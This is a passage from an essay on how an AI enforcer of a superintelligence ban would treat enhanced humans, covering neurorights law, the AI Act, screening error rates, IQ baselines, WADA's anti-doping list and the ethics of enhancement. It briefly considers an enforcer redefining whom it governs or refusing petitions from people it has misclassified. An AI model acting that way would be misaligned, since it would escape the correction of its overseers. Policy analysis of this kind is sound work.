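*Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (Ienca and Andorno, 2017) made the most influential case for "neurorights", human rights that protect the brain and mind. *Neurorights* lists the usual four: cognitive liberty (control over one's own mental processes), mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity (the preservation of a person's identity). Ienca and Andorno were partly worried about criminals who hack an implant and override the user's signals. An enforcer that remotely limited an implant would use much the same technique, so its legal authority and its reasons would have to distinguish its actions from a criminal's.

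UNESCO's 194 member states adopted the first global standard on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. The recommendation supports freedom of thought and people's control over their own minds and bodies, according to UN News (2025). CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* adds that the recommendation urges governments to protect mental privacy in national law and warns about products that foster dependency. The Canada, Germany and UK National Commissions for UNESCO (2026) list surveillance, coercion and security uses among the dangers of neurotechnology, and an AI enforcer might well use it for all three. But the recommendation isn't binding, as Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* notes.

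Chile has had binding rules since 2021, when it amended its constitution to require special legal protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data that one of its headsets had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment. The case involved a consumer product and one man's recordings, so it doesn't settle what a state could do to prevent a catastrophe.

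Europe protects mental integrity mainly through the right to private life. Ligthart argues that this right should cover any significant interference with the mind, even if harmless, such as secretly stimulating someone's brain to make them happier. States can still justify an interference if it has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Preventing human extinction is a legitimate aim, so most disputes would be about whether a milder measure would have worked. Some protections are absolute, including the prohibition of torture and the right to freedom of thought. A God Machine that removed intentions would be very hard to reconcile with freedom of thought, whatever its purpose.

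The EU's AI Act would apply to the enforcer as well as to implants, because the enforcer is an AI system. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025. Elizalde Carranza, in *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act*, examines the ban most relevant to the brain. It applies only when AI uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, seriously distorts someone's ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Brain stimulation can meet these conditions because it can change behaviour without the person perceiving anything, but a device that only reads brain signals generally can't, because it doesn't alter what anyone does. The ban would apply to the God Machine when it changed someone's mind and caused significant harm, but would not stop it from reading everybody's thoughts.

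The Act also prohibits AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. An enforcer that restricted people because they were clever and ambitious would do something very similar. However, the Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and a government that ran an AI enforcer would almost certainly claim the exemption.

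Elizalde Carranza thinks the Act may make new neurorights unnecessary. That is plausible for companies and employers, but much less so for an AI enforcer. All these protections depend on courts that can give orders to whoever broke the rules, and no court could make a sufficiently powerful enforcer obey. Drafters who want people to keep these rights would have to write them into the enforcer's instructions.

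### Two kinds of mistake

An enforcer can restrict someone harmless or miss someone dangerous. Suppose a million healthy people have implants and ten of them are preparing to build a forbidden AI. A screening method flags nine of the ten, but also 1% of everyone else, about 10,000 people. If the enforcer disconnected everyone flagged, it would injure about 1,100 innocent people for each builder it stopped.

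More checks would help. If a second check were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would leave about eight builders and 100 innocent people. A third would leave about seven builders and one innocent person, but by then nearly three of the ten builders would have escaped.

Someone who expects a superintelligence to kill everyone might say that three escaped builders are far worse than 10,000 unnecessary operations. If each builder had a 1% chance of success, missing one would cause 80 million deaths on average. The enforcer should then disconnect all 10,000 people after the first check, and the rest of the million in case the tenth builder was among them. By the same reasoning, it should confine every competent AI researcher, with or without an implant.

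Few supporters of a ban would accept that conclusion. A ban that leaves unenhanced experts free already allows some risk from each of them. If the enforcer limits the AI that a suspect's implant connects to and watches what the suspect buys and builds, the suspect may be no more dangerous than one of those experts. Disconnecting the implant would then add very little safety, however many lives are at stake. Treating innocent people harshly could increase the danger, because other users would hide their implants and avoid doctors, and the enforcer would know less about them.

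The enforcer can also undo some mistakes more easily than others. A wrongly suspected person who loses access to an AI for a month can get it back, perhaps with compensation. Removing an implant may cause permanent harm, and a superintelligence, once created, could be impossible to reverse. It therefore makes sense to limit the linked AI on fairly weak evidence, but to require strong evidence of an actual attempt before disconnecting or confining anyone.

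This approach would fail if the prohibited AI ran entirely inside the implant, with no outside link to cut. The enforcer might then have to act on the device at once, but it could try installing a permitted version of the software before considering surgery. Designers could make that easier by separating the functions a patient depends on from everything else. Otherwise, the enforcer might be unable to remove the dangerous part without also taking away the person's speech.

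## Keeping the classification right as people change

Even with a good test and a restrained enforcer, the rule could go wrong within a few generations while its wording stayed the same. "Superhuman" means above some group of humans, and the drafters have to decide which group. A fixed baseline compares everyone with one population, such as the people alive when the ban began. A moving baseline compares them with whoever is alive at the time.

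A ban that mentions "an IQ of 160" can still have a moving baseline, because publishers bring out new editions of IQ tests from time to time and reset the average score to 100. The baseline moves with the population if the enforcer uses the latest edition, and stays fixed if it keeps using the original.

### A fixed line and a rising average

Suppose a ban prohibits anyone from exceeding an IQ of 160 on the scale of its first year. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15, the distance from the average person to the line, in standard deviations, is:

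z = (160 − average) ÷ 15

The table shows what happens as the average rises, for a world population of 8.2 billion.

| Average on the original scale | z | Share above the line | People above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 260,000 |
| 115 | 3 | 1 in 740 | 11 million |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 190 million |

A rise of 15 points puts about 40 times as many people over the line, and a rise of 30 points about 700 times as many. After a 30-point rise, a rule meant for very rare minds would apply to roughly one pupil in every two classrooms.

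Test scores have already risen by this much once, in what psychologists call the Flynn effect. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* puts the rise at about three points a decade, or about 30 points between 1909 and 2013. If governments had adopted the ban in 1909, it would have covered one person in 44 by 2013.

The choice of test would also have mattered. Over the same period, scores rose by about 35 points on tests of fluid intelligence, which use unfamiliar problems, and by about 25 on tests of acquired knowledge. A cutoff of 160 would have included one person in 21 on the fluid intelligence tests and one in 102 on the knowledge tests.

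According to *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, researchers most often attribute the rise in IQ test scores to better nutrition around birth, medical care and schooling. An enforcer that looked for drugs and implants would have found nothing to prohibit, even as more people passed its threshold.

These people were probably not more dangerous. By 2013 norms, the average person of 1909 would score about 70, low enough for a psychologist to consider diagnosing intellectual disability, yet most people in 1909 were plainly not disabled. *To g or Not to g?* analysed the scores of 1,187 children tested between 1957 and 1999. The gains varied widely between parts of the test and were not proportional to how well each part reflects general ability. *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* adds that tests often don't measure quite the same thing in different generations. The enforcer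 might therefore restrict millions of people largely because they were used to the kind of puzzle in the test.

Drafters can't fix this by building the trend into the rule, because the trend has changed. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* reports that gains have weakened since the 1980s and that scores have fallen in several countries, including Denmark, Finland and the United States. Better nutrition and medical care may already have produced most of the gains they can. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites a synthesis that found declines in 13 countries. If drafters raised the line by three points a decade and scores stopped rising, the line would reach 190 after a century, and only about eight people in the world would score above it.

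### A baseline that moves with the population

The enforcer could instead measure the living population regularly and keep the line four standard deviations above the current average. About one person in 31,600 would always be above the line, but the line would rise with the average, without limit. Suppose each generation gained seven points, about the gain now promised for the best embryo selection. Selection alone would run out of genetic variation, but other methods might continue the gains. After ten generations, the average person would score 170 on the original scale and the line would be at 230, though no generation would have broken the rule.

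A moving baseline can also fall. *Students' intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling* found that students tested during the pandemic in 2020 scored 7.62 points lower than a 2002 sample. If a whole population lost that much, someone who had scored 155 would score about 163 on the new scale. The enforcer would then have to prohibit that person, even though their own ability hadn't changed.

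The moving baseline is most dangerous when it sets the limit for machines. In the earlier research-project example, an expert and a permitted AI each completed 27% of the projects alone, and together they completed 81%. If the enforcer measured people with their usual assistants, 81% would become the human level, and the enforcer would have to permit an AI that could complete 81% by itself. People would then work with the new AI and raise the human level again, so the limit on permitted AI would keep rising.

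Drafters can prevent this by comparing machines only with unenhanced people, much as the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons refers to unenhanced vision. That works while there are enough unenhanced people to test. If a gene therapy became as common as vaccination, those who had refused it might be few and unusual, and the enforcer would have to use old records, which would again be a fixed baseline.

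### Many small steps

The moving baseline is a practical version of the sorites paradox, a puzzle usually credited to the ancient Greek philosopher Eubulides. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one. It seems to follow that no amount of sand is a heap. The same argument works for enhanced people:

1. A person with an IQ of 100 is not superhuman.
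2. If a person is not superhuman, neither is someone who scores one point higher.
3. Therefore nobody is superhuman, whatever their score.

The conclusion is absurd, so most philosophers reject the second step, but they disagree about why it fails. Timothy Williamson argues that there is a sharp boundary but people can't know where it is. Kit Fine argues that any reasonable way of making the word precise would put a boundary somewhere, but that nothing in the word's meaning makes one place more correct than another. Lawmakers don't need to wait for an answer. They let people vote at 18, although nobody matures overnight, because a somewhat arbitrary line is better than none. If they adopt a moving baseline, they give up this solution, because the second step of the paradox becomes law.

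Software updates could cause the problem within a few years. Suppose the enforcer approves any update that improves an implant user's performance by less than 5%, and the manufacturer releases a monthly update that improves it by 2%. Every update passes, and after ten years the user performs about 11 times as well as at the start (1.02^120). If the enforcer compared each update with the version it first approved, the third update would fail.

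That would be very strict and might leave patients with outdated software. A better rule would approve small steps quickly but require a full review whenever the total gain since the last full review passed 50%, which in this example would happen after 21 months. The reviewers should also see the total gain since the beginning, or they could make the same mistake more slowly. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly wrote that each generation of his colleagues took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, so they underestimated how far the stocks had fallen.

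### How sport revises its list

Neither baseline stays right by itself, so someone has to be able to correct it. MIRI's draft would give member states that power, but no one has tried it. Sports regulators have more experience with such corrections. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), run jointly by governments and the Olympic movement, has published a Prohibited List of substances and methods every year since 2004.

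WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) allows the agency to put anything on its prohibited list that meets two of three criteria: it may improve performance, it may harm the athlete's health, or it violates the "spirit of sport". WADA must revise the list at least once a year, after consulting governments and sports bodies. WADA's science director, Olivier Rabin, describes the cycle in an interview, *An explanation of how the World Anti-Doping Agency decides which substances are* (2016). Experts meet in January, draft a list in April, collect comments until the end of July and revise the draft in August. The Executive Committee approves it in September, and it takes effect the following January.

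Rabin receives more than 100 comments a year, some of which contradict each other. Evidence is also often scarce, because researchers have tested a drug only on people who are ill, and testing banned drugs on elite athletes would be unethical. An AI enforcer would have the same difficulty with implants, since nearly everything known about them comes from patients with severe disabilities.

Most categories on the list are open, meaning they also cover substances that resemble the named examples. For example, in September 2003 the American sprinter Kelli White was in danger of losing two world titles over modafinil, which WADA was only then about to name for the first time, according to Deseret News' *Caffeine, Sudafed may be taken off Oly list*. *The 2026 Prohibited List*, from Britain's anti-doping agency UKAD, names two of modafinil's chemical relatives, flmodafinil and fladrafinil, as new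 examples of stimulants that were already prohibited. Open categories stop chemists from escaping a ban by slightly changing a molecule, but athletes can't always tell what they are allowed to take.

Athletes who need a prohibited medicine can apply for a therapeutic use exemption and appeal if officials refuse. Under the Code, an unreasonably long delay in deciding counts as a refusal, so athletes can appeal that too.

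WADA can also monitor a substance without prohibiting it. Laboratories report how often they find the substance, without identifying the athletes, and a positive result is not an offence. WADA is monitoring weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, which it decided not to prohibit for 2027 (Mile. A Minute., *Weight-loss drugs like Ozempic and Mounjaro avoid WADA’s banned list in 2027*, 2026).

### Why caffeine came off the list

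The International Olympic Committee restricted caffeine in 1984. From 1985, athletes failed a test if they had more than 12 micrograms of it per millilitre of urine. According to the *International society of sports nutrition position stand*, officials chose that limit to spare ordinary coffee drinkers. That limit corresponds to about 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, more than three times the dose that improves performance. A 70-kilogram athlete could therefore take about 700 milligrams over several hours and still pass, when around 200 would have been enough.

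Some athletes still tested over the limit. Inger Miller lost a bronze medal from the 1999 world indoor championships because of caffeine, and Letitia Vriesde lost a Pan American gold in August 2003. *The effects of caffeine, nicotine, ethanol, and tetrahydrocannabinol on exercise performance* notes that people break down caffeine at very different rates, so two athletes who drank the same amount could get different test results.

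WADA removed caffeine from its banned list in January 2004. "Let's be reasonable," its president, Dick Pound, said in *Cold cures and caffeine taken off banned list* (Sharon, 2003). One reason was that caffeine is in so many foods and drinks that a limit could punish people for their diet. The Australian Institute of Sport gives a related reason, that everyday amounts already improved performance. A limit therefore could not have separated people who took caffeine to enhance their performance from people who had it with breakfast.

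Some coaches objected that caffeine obviously worked. Cyclingnews' *Caffeine to be restricted again?* criticized WADA's website for giving no explanation, although WADA (2003) had produced a committee review of the removals. WADA later considered restoring the restriction but has only monitored caffeine since. It did return pseudoephedrine, a cold remedy removed at the same time, to the list after studies showed that large doses could improve performance. It set the limit high enough to allow normal medical use.

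Caffeine came off sport's list of banned substances largely because almost everyone consumed it. That makes sense for a race, which only ranks the runners, so nobody gains an advantage if they all drink coffee. It would be a bad reason to exempt an enhancement from an AI ban, because the danger from AI depends on what people can build, however common the enhancement is. If every AI researcher became equally more capable, their ranking would stay the same, but they would all be closer to being able to build a superintelligence.

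For this reason, a fixed baseline is the better starting point, particularly for machines. It still needs correcting, because a published shortcut could make a superintelligence easier to build and leave the original baseline too high.

### What an AI enforcer could copy

Monitoring is the most useful feature to copy. An enforcer that noticed a new implant could collect anonymous results for a few years before anyone decided whether to restrict it. Exemptions with a right of appeal would protect patients, and open categories would cover AI designs the drafters hadn't imagined. Open categories are much less suitable for rules about people, because people need to know before an operation whether they may keep the implant.

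Copying WADA's two-out-of-three rule would be a mistake. The rule lets WADA prohibit something that doesn't improve performance if it is unhealthy and against the spirit of sport. An AI ban with a similar criterion about the spirit of humanity could prohibit a harmless implant because people found it repugnant. Drafters should require evidence of danger in every case.

WADA's protection against legal challenges would also be a poor fit for an AI ban. Athletes can dispute a test result, but the Code doesn't let them argue that a substance shouldn't be on the list. An athlete who objects to the list can stop competing, but nobody could opt out of a worldwide ban.

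People also need relief when a rule turns out to be wrong. When WADA took caffeine off its banned list, the head of its medical research committee said WADA could not reopen old cases. The 2027 Code goes a little further by letting athletes who are still suspended over a substance WADA has removed ask for a shorter suspension. An AI enforcer could do better by automatically restoring access to a linked AI as soon as the restriction ended.

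A yearly cycle like sport's would be too slow for software that a company can replace overnight. The enforcer could have the power to suspend an update for, say, 90 days. The suspension would then lapse unless human officials confirmed it.

### Who may change the rule

WADA separates the people who write the list from the laboratories that test athletes and the court that hears appeals. An AI enforcer able to revise its own definitions could decide whom it had power over. It could do much the same by choosing whom to include when it measured the baseline. People should therefore choose the baseline population and publish the choice, and leave only the measuring to the AI.

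Changing WADA's Code itself takes two-thirds of its board, including majorities of both the government members and the Olympic members who vote. Neither group can rewrite the rules alone, but it also matters who has a seat. *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition* (相, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Executive Committee unanimously approved limits on the host country's role in drug testing at the Olympics. The United States, which will host the 2028 Games, opposed the limits but had no vote because it had lost its place on the committee in 2025 for not paying its dues (马 and 王, 2026, *WADA执委同意提高兴奋剂检查独立性 洛杉矶奥运会东道主检查权责受限*). A great power that lost its vote on an AI ban in this way might stop cooperating with the enforcer.

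People who ask to change a rule about enhancement will often be enhanced themselves, since the rule restricts them most. They would know better than anyone how it affects them, but they would also benefit from loosening it. If they were much cleverer than the officials, the officials might be unable to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one. Ignoring them would waste the best evidence available, but accepting whatever they said would in effect let them make the rules.

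Under the new Olympic rule, the host country's anti-doping agency may no longer choose which athletes to test, but it can still supply intelligence. Letting enhanced people give evidence about an exemption but not vote on it could similarly be a partial solution. Unenhanced officials aren't neutral either, though, because they may fear for their jobs or influence.

Drafters could instead copy WADA's double majority and require the consent of both enhanced and unenhanced representatives. If the two groups had equal numbers of seats and all the enhanced representatives agreed, a two-thirds rule alone would require only a third of the unenhanced representatives to agree, while the double majority would require more than half. But once nearly everyone was enhanced, a few unenhanced people could block every amendment, and if none were left, no amendment could ever pass. The text would have to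 provide for both situations from the start.

Officials could also ask for evidence they can check, such as a repeatable experiment or a computer-verified proof. A proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, so officials would still have to judge whether the assumptions were realistic. They would often learn more from a small trial with a time limit.

Worse, an enforcer that had classed some enhanced people as prohibited AI might refuse to accept their petitions, leaving the people best placed to point out the error with no way to report it. To prevent this, drafters should say that nobody loses the right to petition, vote or appeal because of an enhancement.

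### Expiry dates, reviews and locks

Drafters can also decide in advance when a rule comes up for change. The three usual methods differ mainly in what happens if nobody acts.

| Method | If nobody acts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The rule ends | Opponents only have to block its renewal, or renewal becomes a formality |
| Scheduled review | The old rule continues | The reviewers can't agree |
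| Locked entry | The entry continues, and nobody may change it | A mistake lasts as long as the enforcer |

The American ban on many semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress adopted several surveillance powers that were due to expire at the end of 2005, but it kept extending them, and some lasted until 2020.

An expiry date is risky for the central ban on superintelligence. If the ban needed renewal every ten years and each renewal had a 95% chance of passing, it would have about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of surviving 20 renewals. The AI Nanny's 200-year mandate would need only one renewal decision, but nobody could use renewal to correct the rules before then.

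The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has used both expiry and review. It originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. They still hold regular review conferences, but those of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document, and the treaty stayed in force. That kind of failure is tolerable for a ban on building superintelligence, but it could leave a person who has lost the use of an implant because of an outdated baseline waiting for decades.

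Locked entries are only as good as the judgement of the people who lock them. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish the protection of human dignity, and few people regret that. The United States Constitution forbade any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress end the import of slaves. An AI enforcer would have upheld both provisions equally well, and the God Machine would likewise uphold any mistakes in its permanent lists.

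These methods suit different parts of a ban. The prohibition on building a machine superintelligence could continue indefinitely, with regular reviews and a high threshold for weakening it. Restrictions on enhanced people should expire unless officials renew them with fresh evidence. A lapse there would be less dangerous because the enforcer would still test the machines and watch for attempts to build a superintelligence. If drafters lock anything, they should lock the right to appeal and to propose amendments. They should be least willing to lock the definition of "human", because it is the part most likely to become wrong as people change.

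## What a fixed ban decides about human development

Since a fixed definition of "human" could go so badly wrong, drafters may prefer to leave enhancement out of the ban. MIRI's draft does so, and there are good political reasons for it. A government that forbids gene editing and one that funds it could both sign a treaty that covers only AI. Each could tell its voters that the treaty is neutral because it stops people from building superintelligence and otherwise leaves them to develop as they like.

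### Whether a silent ban can be neutral

Political philosophers distinguish neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect. Motorcycle helmet laws usually have no religious aim, but they affect Sikhs who wear turbans more than other riders. An AI ban could also be neutral in aim, but its effects would not be neutral. Companies, armies and patients would still have problems too hard for today's best people. Without the prospect of a stronger AI, they would have more reason to pay for stronger human minds.

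The enforcer also has to respond to cases the text doesn't mention, and under a fixed ban its response becomes the permanent rule. If it discovers a thousand linked implants and leaves them alone, the ban in effect allows enhancement, but if it acts against them, the ban caps human ability. It could also postpone the decision by waiting for instructions, but then somebody must have the authority to give them.

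MIRI's draft would also restrict at least one kind of enhancement, whole-brain emulation. MIRI's 2024 strategy statement reports a proposal by Soares that researchers should stop trying to build AGI and work on cognitive enhancement or whole-brain emulation instead. An emulated person, or upload, would run on a computer, so it would count as an AI under the draft even on the narrowest reading of "computational system", and its learning would count as training. At 10^15 FLOP per second, the middle estimate for matching a brain's performance, an upload running a thousand times faster than a brain would pass the limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. A detailed emulation would probably need far more computation and pass the limit sooner. The draft would not limit how long a genetically enhanced person could study.

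### If the ban allows enhancement

Enhancement would then be the only lawful route to intelligence far beyond today's best, and some of the money that now goes into AI would move to it. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres cites an estimate of about $1.5 trillion for one year's spending on the race to superintelligence. That presumably includes a lot of ordinary computing, but 1% of it would still be $15 billion, or 60 times the funding Merge Labs announced at its launch.

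Some supporters of an AI halt are already recruiting for this work. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, invites investors, scientists and regulators to help build the field. It argues that if cleverer people advanced science and medicine quickly, there would be much less reason to rush into superhuman AI. A comment under *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* makes a similar case for germline engineering, which changes DNA that children inherit. The commenter thinks "many genius humans" would be much safer than a superintelligent machine and provide most of the same benefits. This could make a ban easier to accept, because people who had hoped AI would cure their diseases could hope that enhanced humans would do so instead.

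Human enhancement also attracts commercial interest outside the AI debate. *The Enhanced Games are like the Olympics with steroids* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes the competition's founder as being "on a mission to build a new superhumanity".

Investors would probably put more money into implants and ways of combining experts with permitted AI than into embryo selection. A company could sell a better version of either within a few years, while a selected embryo takes two decades to become an adult. A ban that treated all enhancements alike would therefore still favour systems that closely couple people with machines, where the enhanced person's human motives offer the least reassurance.

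Governments that had given up racing each other to build AI could start racing to enhance their citizens. If every couple in one country chose the best of ten embryos, the next generation there could include several times as many exceptionally intelligent people. A rival that waited to see how those children turned out would be a generation behind, so it would be tempted to start sooner. This race would be much slower than the AI race, giving diplomats time to negotiate. But governments would find it hard to check that others were keeping an agreement to stop, because embryo selection leaves no physical trace, unlike AI chips, which inspectors can count.

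### Bostrom's mindless outsourcers

Competition could also cause harm that nobody intends. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) argues against the "Panglossian view" that evolution will keep producing good outcomes because it has produced consciousness, language and science so far. In one scenario, people upload themselves and make many copies. Engineers then learn to separate a mind into modules. An upload hires an arithmetic module instead of knowing arithmetic, then a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module to run its personal life.

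Each purchase makes the upload more productive, so over time the uploads that buy outcompete those that insist on doing their own thinking. The economy could end up full of structures more intelligent than any human, with nobody conscious left to benefit. Bostrom fears this absence of experience but has no objection to minds made of silicon.

In a milder scenario, the workers remain conscious but do nothing except repetitive work. Bostrom suggests that displays such as dancing and joking may have evolved partly because they advertise qualities that are hard to fake. If an auditor could inspect a mind and certify its abilities, nobody would need these displays to show what they can do, and minds that skipped them might earn more.

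Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome, and the first depends on uploading, which nobody can do. But a slower version could still happen under a permanent ban. MIRI's draft expressly permits narrow AI, so a person could hand over accounts, letters and investments to separate systems, each well below the ban's threshold. Testing each system separately would therefore reveal nothing to prohibit. This would be far less bad than Bostrom's ending because the person would still be conscious, but they might have very little left to think about.

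Bostrom rejects the general strategy of preventing such minds from arising, because nobody can predict the effects of new combinations of abilities, and even growing up changes what a person wants. Reliable prevention might require a completely static society that banned individual experiments and enhancement, which he calls a "fossilized world" and considers undesirable in itself. Even such a society might not prevent them, since some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure if that helped them get ahead.

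Bostrom would rather use taxes and subsidies than ban outsourcing. A ban would be simple but wasteful, because outsourcing is often the most efficient way to do a job. A tax would leave it in use where it brings the greatest returns, and subsidies would help the kinds of mind people value to compete. He reserves prohibition for clear and specific dangers, such as a powerful AI with goals hostile to human values. He doubts that a free market would protect the kinds of mind people value. More productive minds might steal other people's property or get laws changed in their favour, and people's values might drift. Everybody might also want conscious life to continue but leave somebody else to pay for it.

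If outsourcers started with 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grew by 3% a year while everyone else's grew by 2%, they would own half the world's wealth after about 470 years. A tax that removed the extra percentage point would keep their share at 1%. But if only one country imposed the tax, less scrupulous countries would outgrow it. Bostrom therefore concludes that only a singleton could control human evolution.

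An enforcer like the Gatekeeper would be powerful enough to be that singleton, but it would have the wrong instructions. It could enforce a narrow ban on dangerous minds, which Bostrom treats as a minor part of the solution, but it could not collect a tax, pay a subsidy or settle a property dispute. If people were gradually outsourcing their lives, it could only prohibit the practice or do nothing.

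An AI ban wouldn't prevent governments from agreeing on a common tax, but they would have to solve the coordination problem themselves. Drafters could instead let the enforcer run the tax system as well. That would probably be more dangerous than the coordination problem, and Bostrom himself warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

### If the ban caps human ability

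If the enforcer applies the ban to enhanced people, the cleverest people of the ban's first year may be close to the cleverest there will ever be. Hardly anyone would feel the limit directly, because nearly everyone is far below it. The loss would mainly be discoveries that nobody made. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes an imaginary tribe of *Australopithecus*, small-brained relatives of early humans, debating whether to raise their intelligence to the modern human level. The tribe could not have foreseen modern technology, let alone literature or music.

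Bostrom and Ord suspect that much of the opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. In one study they cite, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of those with a very reliable supply preferred to keep it, and fewer than 6% wanted a cheaper, less reliable service. Of the customers who already had that less reliable service, 58% preferred to keep it, and fewer than 6% wanted the more reliable one.

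The reversal test is a way to detect this bias. It consists of asking someone who believes that raising a trait would make the world worse whether lowering it would make the world better. A person who rejects both changes is claiming that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. At most levels of intelligence, a small change in one direction or the other would improve the results. It would be quite a coincidence if the present human level were an exception, so the person ought to give a reason for thinking that it is.

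Bostrom and Ord examine four possible reasons. One is that evolution might have found the best level, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. But scarce food and dangerous births once limited the size of the brain, and those limits matter much less today. Evolution also favoured reproduction over happiness. Another reason is that the change would cost too much, a common argument against introducing the metric system in the United States. Bostrom and Ord reply that schools would have to rewrite their curricula only once, while the benefits of greater ability would be permanent.

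The third reason is risk, but unexpected results can be good as well as bad, and cleverer people might prevent other disasters. The last reason comes from philosophers who think morality requires us to benefit people who will exist anyway but gives us no reason to create happier people instead. Bostrom and Ord answer that this still leaves reasons to enhance people who already exist. Almost everyone agrees it would be foolish to make yourself less intelligent by eating lead paint. Older people might also benefit from a more capable younger generation.

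They add a double reversal test to deal with all these reasons at once. Suppose a poison enters the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain, and a safe gene therapy can permanently raise intelligence by just enough to compensate. Most people would take the therapy. Years later the poison is about to disappear, and everyone will become cleverer than people were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. But the result is the same as if people had enhanced themselves without any poisoning, so it is hard to see why enhancement would be bad.

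This is a powerful argument against capping small gains, but it has limits. In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2020) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlook one way of meeting the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they think. Bostrom and Ord accept that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a peak than a narrow one, and that it can't fully answer objections based on duties or rights.

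In a footnote, they repeat the poisoning story several times, until average intelligence is far above today's, and ask at which step people should have stopped. This argument has the same weakness as the sorites argument about heaps of sand. A series of steps can end somewhere bad even if no single step looks like a mistake.

An AI ban also gives supporters of a cap on human ability an answer to the reversal test that Bostrom and Ord didn't consider. The drafters would design the enforcer's defences to stop researchers of present ability, so slightly more able researchers might get past them. Present ability could therefore be just below a dangerous level, and the drafters' design would explain why. This is a fair reply, but it supports strengthening the defences at least as much as it supports holding people back.

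### The case for limits

Several philosophers defend limits for reasons that have little to do with AI. Michael Sandel's *The Case against Perfection* (2004) argues that parents should welcome their children as gifts, an attitude he calls "openness to the unbidden". A parent who chooses a child's talents may come to treat the child as a project. He also thinks people share more willingly with the less fortunate when they regard their own talents as luck. Bostrom and Ord admit that his view may pass the reversal test, since he seems to think parents already have too much control and would be better off with less. His argument is strongest against parents who design their children and doesn't obviously justify a limit on how intelligent anyone may be.

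Jürgen Habermas, in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), worries more about the child's freedom. A daughter whose parents push her towards music can argue with them and eventually refuse. If they chose her genes for that purpose, she can't argue with the genes, and she may not feel that she is the sole author of her own life. Bostrom and Ord sum up this kind of objection as a charge of "tyranny" of the living over the unborn. The objection applies even more strongly to a permanent cap. The people who wrote the cap into a fixed ban would decide how capable later generations could become, and those generations could never argue with them or reverse the decision.

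Francis Fukuyama argues in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that enhancement could threaten equality. He thinks equal rights rest on a nature all humans share, including an essential quality he calls Factor X. If some people changed that nature in themselves or their children, they might stop regarding the rest as equals. The fear is reasonable, given how societies have treated groups they considered inferior. But people already differ enormously in intelligence and still have equal rights in law, so a few extra IQ points would hardly destroy the basis for those rights. Fukuyama wanted governments to regulate the technology, which would let them change the rules later, as a permanent ban would not.

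Nicholas Agar endorses "moderate" enhancement, which takes people to levels within or close to what is currently possible for humans, and rejects "radical" enhancement, which takes them far beyond those levels. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) gives Agar's examples of the limits people have already reached: Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed and Jeanne Calment's 122-year life. Agar thinks that anyone who fully understood radical enhancement would prefer to stay much as they are.

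Of these positions, Agar's would be the easiest to turn into a rule. It would allow stimulants, implants that restore speech and embryo selection as clinics now offer it. An average person who gained 40 IQ points would stay within the existing human range, but a brilliant physicist who gained as much would exceed it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope for researchers beyond Einstein's level, who would be harder to classify because they seem to fall near Agar's boundary.

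Pope Leo XIV devoted part of his first encyclical, published in May 2026, to the same subject. According to the National Catholic Register's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Leo describes transhumanism as using technology to increase people's performance and capabilities. Posthumanists go further and hope that humanity will surpass itself by merging with machines and the environment. Leo objects that people now see illness, old age and vulnerability mainly as defects. He writes that "humanity flourishes not despite limitations, but often through them". This argument starts from ordinary human experience, according to the commentary, so a reader can accept it without being a Christian.

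Many people have learned patience or compassion from caring for a sick relative, and Leo is right that a life without limits might leave less room for either. But a reversal test would show that few of them want more illness in the world for that reason. Leo could reply that he is criticising an attitude to limits, not claiming that the present amount of suffering is ideal. However, an enforcer can't police attitudes without reading minds, and Leo's argument doesn't establish where the enforcer should set a ceiling.

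Some Catholics disagree with Pope Leo. In *Teilhard de Chardin points to what Pope Leo missed in 'Magnifica Humanitas'*, the theologian Ilia Delio (2026) asks what it means to be human in the age of AI. She summarises the encyclical's answer as "remain" and says that it is too small for the tradition Leo invokes. Since even members of one church disagree this much, drafters can't expect the whole world to agree on a ceiling before the ban begins.

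### If the ban postpones the decision

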